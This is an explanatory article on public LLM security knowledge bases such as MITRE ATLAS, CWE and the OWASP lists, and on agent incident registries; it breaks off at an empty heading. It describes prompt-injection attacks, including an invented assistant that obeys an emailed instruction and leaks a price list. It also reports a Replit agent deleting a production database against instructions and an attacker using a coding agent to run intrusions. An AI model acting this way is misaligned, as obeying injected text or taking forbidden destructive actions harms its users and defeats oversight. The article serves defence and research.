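# Shared knowledge bases for LLM security: attack patterns, defences, tool tests and incident records

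## What LLM security knowledge bases record

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Companies now build them into email clients, coding tools and customer-service systems, and attackers have found ways to make those products leak data or take actions their owners did not want. Security practitioners keep public records of these attacks, the design errors behind them, defences and real incidents. These collections, called LLM security knowledge bases, range from catalogues with numbered entries to a page of links that one volunteer keeps up to date.

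Many LLM security knowledge bases borrow their form from three older resources for ordinary software, all of which began at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, meaning an exploitable flaw in a particular product. MITRE's *History* dates the CVE List to 1999. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) grew out of that work and names weaknesses, which are types of design or coding error that can occur in many products. ATT&CK names techniques, which are general methods of attack not tied to any product or event. Version 20, from October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). "Flaw" is the broadest of these terms and covers any condition or behaviour that makes a breach of a safety or security policy possible,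 with or without an attacker.

### How an LLM application is put together

The model is only one part of the product. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that tell the model what its job is. The user types a request. The application then fetches text that looks relevant, such as recent messages, web pages or documents from a company archive. It joins the system prompt, the request and the fetched text into one sequence and passes it to the model.

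If a model can only write answers, the damage is limited to bad text and whatever a person does with it. Tools remove that limit. A tool is a function that the application runs when the model requests it, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. The model writes its request in an agreed format, the application carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues, sometimes for many rounds. The application needs credentials to do this, often the user's own. An agent is a system in which a language model acts through tools with authority delegated by a user. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Incident Registry* that agent failures are failures of the whole system, because the model's behaviour has consequences only in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted text and delegated authority.

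The problem arises when the application combines instructions and data into a single input for the model. In older software, a programmer can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, so a customer's name that looks like a command does no harm. Developers do mark where the system prompt ends and train models to give it more weight than other text, but this training only makes models tend to favour the system prompt, and the software doesn't enforce that priority. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the weakness entry for this problem, explains that developers design LLMs to treat all instructions as legitimate, so the model often has no way to pick out the malicious ones.

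In a prompt injection attack, someone supplies text that the model takes as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or email that the system reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the application. People often confuse prompt injection with a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. A jailbreak doesn't require a third party or stolen data.

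### One leak, five records

In an invented example, Dana works at a small wholesaler and has an email assistant that can read her mail, open files on the company drive and send messages in her name. She asks it to summarise the overnight mail, which includes a message in which a stranger instructs the assistant to send the company's confidential price list to an outside address. The assistant sends the list and gives Dana her summary. She notices nothing wrong until a customer quotes discounts from the list to her.

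A specialist in attack methods would record a technique. In ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems, this would probably be "LLM Prompt Injection". *Prompt Injection*, an independent page that collects identifiers, lists it as AML.T0051. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also lists "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which fits the outgoing message. Entries like these apply to any product with the same design, so a bank that has never heard of Dana can check its own assistant against them. However, they leave out the company, the product and the permission that let the assistant write to strangers. A technique also requires an adversary, so if the assistant had attached the price list to an ordinary reply by mistake, there would be no technique to record, even though Dana would be no better off.

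A developer would rather know the weakness. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities, and requires each entry to cover how and when the mistake enters a product, its usual consequences and possible mitigations. Dana's case seems to fit CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", although MITRE notes there that a different entry might be needed when a prompt draws on third-party sources that should not have been trusted, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. Another candidate is CWE-1426, which covers products that fail to check a model's output against policy, since nothing checked the message that carried the price list out. *Prompt Injection* lists six CWE entries for this one attack. The choice of entry affects the repair, because a developer using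 CWE-1427 would look at the text going in, while one using CWE-1426 would look at the actions coming out. Neither entry records the date, the attacker or the victim.

Vulnerabilities in a commercial assistant are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had time to respond. According to CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one CVE record, published by a partner organisation. Partners authorised to assign CVE identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). For example, CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, describes a prompt injection in GitLab EE, a platform on which companies store and review code, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, with fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can compare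 these numbers with the installed version to see whether to update, which isn't possible with a technique or weakness entry. The short summary has no information on whether anyone exploited the flaw, and the link to GitLab's own discussion requires permission to open.

Dana's employer cares most about the incident, a real event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The incident record is the first to include the date, the company and the lost price list. Kumar and colleagues build their registry around the difference between realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, and demonstrated capability, where someone showed that it could happen. Dana's leak is realized harm. The closest real parallel is an attack known as EchoLeak. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking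 anything in the message. The EchoLeak paper has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues coded the attack as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

Incident records often contain little detail about how an incident happened. Outsiders compile them from public reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public data excludes sensitive material such as browser history or the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it acts. Kumar and colleagues include a field for tool access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 of their records. A postmortem would fill the gap with a published account of the incident's causes and timeline, the controls that failed or worked, and the changes made afterwards, but Dana's employer would have to decide to write one.

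The last of the five records is the mitigation, a measure meant to prevent an attack or limit its damage. MITRE (2023) includes both security concepts and classes of technology in this category. For Dana, one candidate is a rule that the assistant must ask her before it sends any attachment outside the company. Mitigations are the most useful of the five records for somebody building an assistant, but also the easiest to overrate. In CWE-1427, MITRE rates cleaning user-controllable input as highly effective and laying out prompts carefully as moderately effective, but gives no test results with either rating. The entry's worked example is a chatbot that compares two CWE entries, and the fix is to reject any input that is not a well-formed CWE number. That works because a valid input has a fixed form, which an email does not. No simple pattern separates a stranger's request to Dana from a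 stranger's instruction to her assistant, so it is hard to see how the high rating applies to email. MITRE does advise developers to run the same test several times, since the output varies, and to test again whenever the model changes.

### The main resources

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sort sources into those about vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. In practice, these labels are not applied consistently. *AI Security References*, a reading list from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of OWASP (a non-profit that publishes free security guidance), lists two self-described vulnerability databases, AVID and Sightline, under incidents. The column to read first in the table below is therefore the unit recorded, because a resource's name may not match what it records.

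| Resource | Unit recorded | Maintainer | Who may contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique, mitigation or case study | MITRE | Anyone may propose an entry; member companies also work on entries with MITRE |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised report of an attack or accident | MITRE | Anyone may submit; only approved members receive the data |
| OWASP Top 10 lists (LLM applications; agentic applications) | Broad category of risk | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Volunteers who join the project |
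| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | Vulnerability of an AI system, including bias and poor performance, with supporting reports | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Outside contributors may submit entries |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm involving any AI system, with the reports about it | Responsible AI Collaborative | Anyone may submit a report |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed event involving an agent, whether an attack, an accident, a vulnerability or a demonstration | Enkrypt AI | Anyone with a source that the curators can retrieve |
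| Vendor databases (Sightline, Protect AI's AI Exploits) | Vulnerability or working exploit, mostly in AI software components | Security companies | The company controls what it publishes |
| Volunteer guides (OWASP AI Exchange, the "Awesome" lists) | Advice, or a link to a tool, paper or course | Volunteers | Usually anyone, by proposing a change |

Nearly all of these knowledge bases make it easy to submit material, and experts or curators then decide what to include. The Agent Incident Registry requires a source, a description of up to 2,000 characters and a reply address (*Submit an incident*, 2026). Its curators quarantine whatever they cannot verify. When an organisation submits an incident to MITRE's sharing scheme, MITRE in return considers the organisation for membership of the trusted group that receives everyone else's anonymised data (MITRE, 2024).

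Several of these sources define "incident" differently. The Agent Incident Registry includes vulnerabilities and research demonstrations in which nobody was harmed. The AI Incident Database requires a harm or a near miss but covers every kind of AI, so it lists a pedestrian's death under a self-driving car alongside incidents involving LLMs. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 distinct incidents in the database in March 2026. They judge the database and ATLAS to be the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed, and find AVID promising but short of contributors.

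Agent Incident Registry's *About* (2026) carries Enkrypt AI's copyright and asks people to contact the company before reusing the data. An open licence is still to come. The registry's paper lists Anaconda as its authors' employer, and they declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

### From 2020 to 2026

Microsoft and MITRE launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE and Microsoft add data-driven generative AI to MITRE ATLAS*. The website followed in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. ATLAS then grouped its techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker goals, 14 of which came directly from the older ATT&CK catalogue (MITRE, 2021). Sean McGregor published the paper arguing for the AI Incident Database in 2021, and AVID's earliest entries date from 2022.

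LLMs became the main focus in 2023. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February, OWASP had put prompt injection first on its LLM list by October, and MITRE and Microsoft added generative-AI material to ATLAS in November. CWE took longer. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry that became CWE-1427 in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November, 21 months after the Greshake paper. The treatment of indirect injection was still unsettled at that point. MITRE had opened its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024.

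Since 2025 most of the new material has concerned agents. MITRE added agent techniques to ATLAS that year, and OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications on 9 December. In February 2026 MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight, to find the chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). By May ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, and its latest project with industry had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

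In August a coalition of more than 120 organisations released a draft proposal for comment on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would submit a confidential first report within four business days of certain agent incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A month later *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper that draws on 23 experts, reported that there was still no security reporting standard for AI agents. In October MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, bringing the older catalogue closer to the newer ones.

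### What kinds of evidence they contain

Much of what these knowledge bases record is expert judgement about which methods deserve an entry, what each entry covers and which mitigations to list. Many entries also include case reports, which vary in strength as evidence. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to test it. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it.

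Incident databases mostly contain claims that someone else published. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a verbatim quotation in the Agent Incident Registry proves that the source made the claim but does not validate every detail of it. Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve realized harm. That share depends heavily on who chooses to publish, because nobody knows how many emails assistants have read without trouble.

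Test results are much scarcer. Many public collections of attack text can serve as material for tests, but their quality is uneven. Following an evaluation by the security company HiddenLayer, Krawczyk and colleagues recommend four prompt-injection datasets and advise against five, one of which has 602,000 samples and no labels. Readers who want measurements of whether a defence stops an attack usually have to look outside the catalogues for separate experiments.

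## Expert catalogues of attacks: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE and OWASP both rely on experts to decide which attacks belong in their catalogues. MITRE's ATLAS is a database with well over a hundred numbered entries and links between them. A security team can use it to describe what an attacker did, step by step. OWASP publishes two lists of ten broad risks each, one for LLM applications and one for agents. These lists are more useful for deciding which risks to address first.

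### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS groups its techniques by tactic, and some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. In version 2026.07 of the data file from MITRE (2026), most tactics, such as Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and Exfiltration (stealing data), have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker gets to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as poisoning a model or training a stand-in model to practise on. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate.

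Each technique has a short record with an identifier, a description, dates, the kind of system concerned, the matching ATT&CK entry if one exists, and a grade for the strength of the evidence. Mitigations are separate records that link to techniques. Case studies describe an attack as a series of steps, each linked to a technique.

One case study, SesameOp (AML.CS0042), concerns a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker back into a computer. Attackers often run their own server to send orders to a backdoor and receive results, so defenders look for traffic to servers they don't recognise. According to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and contributed to the case study, SesameOp instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. The malicious messages could blend in with ordinary use of AI.

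To map this step, an analyst first identifies the attacker's goal, which is to communicate with a machine already under their control. This is the tactic Command and Control (AML.TA0014, or TA0011 in ATT&CK). The analyst then looks for a technique that describes the method. ATLAS apparently had none that fitted, since Zenity describes the case as the inspiration for a new one, AI Service API (AML.T0096). A team that has never heard of SesameOp can now look up that technique and consider whether anyone would notice odd calls to an AI provider from its own network.

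Mapping an action to a technique still takes judgement. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that closely related ATT&CK techniques often rely on the same low-level operations, so an action seen in isolation is ambiguous. The same problem arises with ATLAS. A request to OpenAI from an office computer might come from a backdoor, but is far more likely to come from someone using it for ordinary work, such as help with a spreadsheet.

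### From submission to published entry

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's latest project with industry made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The website checks each uploaded case study against a fixed format, according to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the public repository behind the site. MITRE keeps the source text of the entries in the repository, tests it automatically and generates the published data file from it.

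These checks will catch a missing field, but MITRE and the experts who work with it must judge whether an attack happened and whether a proposed technique is really new. The repository's front page describes file formats at length but sets no threshold of evidence for a new entry.

Since September 2025, readers have at least been able to see how strong the evidence for each technique is, because MITRE introduced a maturity grade with three levels in that month's release notes. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. ATLAS's definition of "realized" doesn't mention harm, so it doesn't quite match the Agent Incident Registry's use of the word.

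The grades describe the available evidence and have little to do with difficulty. MITRE grades searching journals and conference proceedings for clues about a company's AI as only Feasible, although it is easy to do, presumably because no case study shows an attacker doing it. A sub-technique can also have a different grade from its parent. "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated, so copying the parent's grade would overstate the evidence.

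MITRE lists only three ATLAS updates for 2024, in January, March and October. It has since moved to monthly releases, so new attacks can be added without a half-year delay. MITRE also wanted a quicker way to analyse major events and produced a first Rapid Response Report, which appears to be the OpenClaw investigation of February 2026. As Sundar describes, the analysts mapped the incidents to ATLAS and drew the flow of the attacks to identify chokepoints. A chokepoint is a technique that several attack routes pass through, so blocking it stops more than one attack. The announcement's title refers to the "likeliest" techniques, but the announcement gives no count of incidents, so the word is best read as the analysts' judgement about a new product.

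The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by about half in eight months, from 66 in version 5.0.0 (September 2025) to 101 in version 2026.05 (MITRE, 2026). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November release. Version 5.0.0 also had 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The most recent full totals come from EC-Council, a training company, which counts 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable total for September 2025 would be 112.

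In September 2025 alone, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, most of them about agents, after a collaboration with Zenity. The catalogue grew because experts on agents wrote new entries, so its growth does not show that attacks increased. Some of what they described may have been possible for years.

### How ATLAS compares with ATT&CK

ATT&CK's enterprise section has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, about four times as many as the 170 in ATLAS. ATT&CK also has more supporting material for its entries. Its October 2026 release covers 178 groups of attackers, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns for enterprise systems, along with 703 strategies for detecting attacks. ATLAS has about as many case studies as ATT&CK has campaigns, but no comparable collection of known attackers and their tools.

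ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap less than their shared format suggests. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) assessed 333 ATT&CK techniques, found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for only 33, and had to match the rest by inference. The tactics ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK can also diverge from the originals. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic.

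ATT&CK and ATLAS also differ in the evidence they require. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS also accepts red-team demonstrations, and its Feasible grade covers methods that have worked only in research.

The looser rule makes sense because AI products are new and few victims have published what happened to them. A catalogue restricted to observed attacks would leave out methods that developers could still design against. But the rule can make counts of techniques misleading. Zenity suggests that companies can assess their maturity by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they monitor. A company could raise that percentage by covering a dozen attacks that have only worked in a university lab, while failing to monitor one that criminals use.

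A company can get round this by using the maturity filter on the ATLAS website to count its coverage of Realized techniques separately. Even then, it may be less well protected than its coverage suggests. A MITRE case study of ATT&CK, summarised on the same page as Sundar's post, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in how defenders implement it.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

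SesameOp fits awkwardly in ATLAS because the attackers used an AI company's service to pass messages and weren't trying to fool or damage an AI system. Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI are easy to confuse, but they call for different defences. If a stranger's email tricks the assistant of Dana, the office worker in the invented example, her employer should restrict what the assistant can do. If a criminal instead asks a chatbot to write malware and uses it to break into the company's server, restricting Dana's assistant won't help, but ordinary network security might.

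Attacks that use AI against ordinary systems mostly belong in ATT&CK. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to map a large set of them in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The study examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

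Most of these attackers used Claude for preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used it to develop tools such as malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scale itself, which puts lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight.

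The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The selection of accounts is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Anthropic included only the banned accounts with enough detail to map, so attackers who did very little or hid well are missing, and nobody knows how they compare with those in the sample.

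The study has stronger evidence of what ATT&CK leaves out, because a single clear case is enough to show a gap. Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but the categories failed to separate the most dangerous attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, from the others. GTG-1002 compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries and scored the maximum of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the attack tools, move from one stage to the next and decide what data to take. ATT&CK had no identifier for this kind of autonomous operation.

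A bigger catalogue of the same type wouldn't fully solve this, because a list of techniques records which steps an attacker took, but not who or what chose the next step or how quickly. In attacks involving agents, that may be what a defender most needs to know. In June Anthropic said it was discussing this gap with MITRE. In October MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

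### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP volunteers propose candidate risks, merge those that overlap and vote on what remains. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the first version of the LLM list to May 2023, with later versions in October 2023 and November 2024. The current edition came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) credits it to hundreds of AI security experts.

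For this edition the team also used incident data for the first time. Cyber Security News reports that the vote counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the data for 25%, so a risk that experts take seriously can stay near the top even if the data include few incidents of it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the resulting order, shown here with a short explanation of each risk.

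| Rank | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model takes supplied text as an instruction |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside contains a flaw or malicious code |
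| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without a limit |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model makes false statements that people rely on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Text that the application hides from users, such as a system prompt, leaks out |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the application searches for relevant documents has flaws |
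| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

These risks are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, excessive agency is a design error, and misinformation can occur without an attacker. The categories also change between editions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), prompt injection now includes attacks that cross between media such as text and images, and instructions that persist in an application's memory. Prompt injection has stayed in first place across editions, but the category is now broader, so its rankings are not fully comparable.

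The project leads advise developers to design the surrounding application so that a fooled model can do little damage, rather than rely on building a model that "cannot be fooled". This advice is sensible even if the ranking is wrong.

OWASP (2025) says its agentic list of December 2025 followed more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 people. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They describe an early public draft and a review board with members from NIST (the American standards agency), Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, but do not mention a vote. They also link some of the risks to known cases.

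| Code | Risk | Example in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | None named |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
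| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | None named |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A failure at Replit, a coding platform |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", which is too strong for the evidence they offer. Four of the ten have no named example, and the example for the first is EchoLeak, a demonstration with no documented victim. The ten are therefore not equally well established, though the four without examples may still be real problems. If agents accept forged messages from each other, for instance, something will probably go wrong eventually.

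### What experts get right and wrong

The best argument for expert lists is that they can warn developers before many incidents are recorded. OWASP ranked prompt injection first by October 2023, 20 months before EchoLeak, which gave developers who took the list seriously time to limit what an assistant could send. Developers who waited for incident counts to rise might not have acted even by August 2026, when recorded cases were still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

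Catalogues also give teams a shared vocabulary for security risks. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports in its assessment *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without one often overlook these risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

One correct warning isn't much of a track record, though. A fair score would also count the risks that experts listed but nobody ever exploited. ATLAS's maturity grades could eventually provide that score. MITRE was right to include Feasible techniques early if many of them move up to Realized over the next few years, but its standard was too generous if hardly any do.

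Prompt injection may have stayed at number one for so long because it is the biggest risk, or because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a familiar answer and not move far enough away from it. Voters in 2026 knew the earlier lists, and many had probably spent years giving talks and building products around them. The vote alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to compare it with incident data, as OWASP has now done.

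Overlapping categories make any such comparison harder. OWASP files each incident under both of its lists in the quarterly roundups it publishes alongside its guides. Dana's leak would fit prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency on the LLM list, and at least agent goal hijack and tool misuse on the agentic one. Two careful people could file it differently without either being wrong, and their totals for each category would then differ.

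ATLAS has a similar problem within its single catalogue. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of ways to classify prompt injection, finds that ATLAS entries describe different aspects of an attack. AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) describes the target and how the malicious content arrives, while agentic resource consumption (AML.T0034.002) describes the attacker's goal. A web page that lures a browsing agent into running up a large bill seems to fit both.

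Many of the people who know most about attacks on agents work for companies that sell protection against them, and Zenity is the clearest case. It worked on the September 2025 ATLAS release and says it contributed to five more techniques in the first update of 2026. Its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. When OWASP (2026) announced the new LLM list, it quoted him on the rise of excessive agency to third place. He concluded that the task is to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts, which is close to what Zenity sells. On its ATLAS page, Zenity offers a demo and says that buyers increasingly check whether a vendor maps its detections to ATLAS techniques.

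Vendors' commercial interests are more likely to distort which attacks get written up than to make the entries wrong. Zenity bases the SesameOp case study on publicly documented research, and AI Agent Clickbait describes a plausible problem, although the company's detailed illustration of it is hypothetical. But a company that sells monitoring for agents has a strong incentive to describe attacks that monitoring can catch. Vendors gain little from writing up a problem that customers could fix for free, for example by never giving the agent a password.

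A mix of contributors helps somewhat. Of the 16 companies that MITRE thanks for their work on its latest ATLAS project, five are banks, which buy security products and have little reason to exaggerate a threat. MITRE could also make contributors' interests easier to see. The notes for ATT&CK's October release list 12 contributors, several with their employers. ATLAS's release notes credited Zenity in September 2025. But the technique records, at least the earliest ones, have no field for a contributor, so someone who looks up a single technique can't tell whether a vendor proposed it.

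## Incident records and postmortems

Expert catalogues cover attacks that specialists think developers should prepare for. Incident databases start from public reports of particular events, so they can also include failures that no specialist expected. Their main weakness is that curators can only use what somebody chose to publish. A postmortem can give much more detail because its writers usually have access to the logs, but it covers only one event.

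### How a report becomes a record

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many described the same event, since one discovery can lead to a researcher's blog post, a vendor's advisory and several news stories. To find duplicates, the team looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, similar titles, and reports with the same vendor and date. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

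Each record needs at least one source that the team could retrieve, and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. The team prefers an original source, such as a vendor, a court or the researcher who found the flaw. If the original is unavailable, the team accepts a secondary report but gives the record a lower confidence rating. Thirty of the 487 records have that rating. Another 52 leads still had no retrievable supporting source when the team froze the data in September 2026, so they stayed in quarantine and don't count towards any statistic.

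A record in the registry can represent one event, one vulnerability or a whole campaign. A malware campaign with thousands of victims therefore gets one record, and so does an attack on a single person. If criminals later exploit a disclosed vulnerability, the exploitation gets its own record only when it has a separate source and raises a separate question about harm. The registry leaves out deepfakes, bias audits, and jailbreaks that produce text without a concrete security or safety failure.

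Kumar and colleagues open their paper with two cases from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions not to make changes. The registry lists this as AIR-2025-0061, with realized harm because somebody lost data. It rates the agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one, but within a task that a user had given it.

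The other case is EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The registry lists it as AIR-2025-0039 and codes it as demonstrated. It rates Copilot's autonomy in this case at the lowest level, "assistant", because Copilot fetched the malicious email while handling a user's request. It still counts Copilot as having acted, because no person chose to send the request that would have leaked the data.

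A database that listed EchoLeak and the Replit incident only as data incidents would count them equally, although people lost data only in the Replit incident. EchoLeak is still serious because it could have exposed confidential documents if an attacker had found it first. A company choosing controls for its own assistant may learn more from EchoLeak than from Replit.

The registry classifies attacks as realized or demonstrated regardless of who carried them out. Five of its records come from researchers or responsible disclosure but still count as realized. In one, a research demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part. In another, people downloaded the researchers' test material more than 30,000 times, and it ended up in company repositories.

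### Why 38% is not a failure rate

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. The registry also records how each event became public, and this explains most of the figure. The 38% is therefore not the chance that an agent fails, or that a failure hurts someone.

| Route to disclosure | Meaning | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Somebody observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
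| Safety failure | Something went wrong without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | A finder reported a vulnerability or threat in a real product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that an attack could work | 86 | 3 | 3% |

People usually hear about an agent's mistake because it did damage, since near misses make poor news stories. Researchers who report a vulnerability responsibly are trying to get it fixed before it hurts anyone, so almost none of their reports involve harm. The overall share of records that involve harm therefore depends mostly on how many agent mistakes and how many vulnerability reports the registry contains.

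If researchers had reported another 199 vulnerabilities with the same results, the overall share would have fallen from 38% to 27%, although no agent would have become safer. If the registry had left out both kinds of research, the share would have been 89%. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all the tasks that agents completed without trouble, which nobody has. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's similar warning that its voluntary scheme for reporting aviation problems can't show how often those problems occur.

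The main analysis uses a narrower group of 336 records, in which the system was generative AI and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. This group excludes most of the self-driving cars and other physical machines, which almost always enter the catalogue because something bad happened. Such machines account for only 44 records in the full catalogue, 43 of which involve realized harm.

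Even in the narrower group, a few publishers have a large effect on the share of records that involve realized harm. One independent research site, embracethered.com, supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involves realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share by seven percentage points, to 31%, so the result depends partly on how much one researcher publishes. Excluding the ten largest publishers raises it to 40% but leaves only 166 records.

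The usual 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 20% to 29%, but it assumes that the records are independent, which they aren't when one site supplies more than a fifth of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore also resampled the data by publisher, keeping each publisher's records together, and got a range of 15% to 38%. Even this wider range covers only uncertainty within the collection, not events that nobody disclosed or that the team missed because it searched in English.

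The registry's figures on autonomy are probably the easiest to misuse. In the main analysis, the realized share is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures are weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than they appear, because the groups came to public attention in different ways. In-the-wild attacks or safety failures account for 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records, compared with two of the 25 records for agents that need approval.

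The team checked this by recalculating the shares as if each group had the same mix of disclosure routes. Using the full catalogue, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so most of the pattern disappeared. These adjusted figures aren't reliable either, because some depend on one or two records. More autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the registry can't show whether it does.

The incident record is much better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how common it is. In the main analysis, 34 of the 81 cases of realized harm were safety failures with no adversary. ATLAS has no techniques for these. Kumar and colleagues found the same gap in an agent benchmark that tests only attacks. Even without knowing how common these failures are, a developer can see that blocking malicious text won't prevent them.

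### How far to trust the labels

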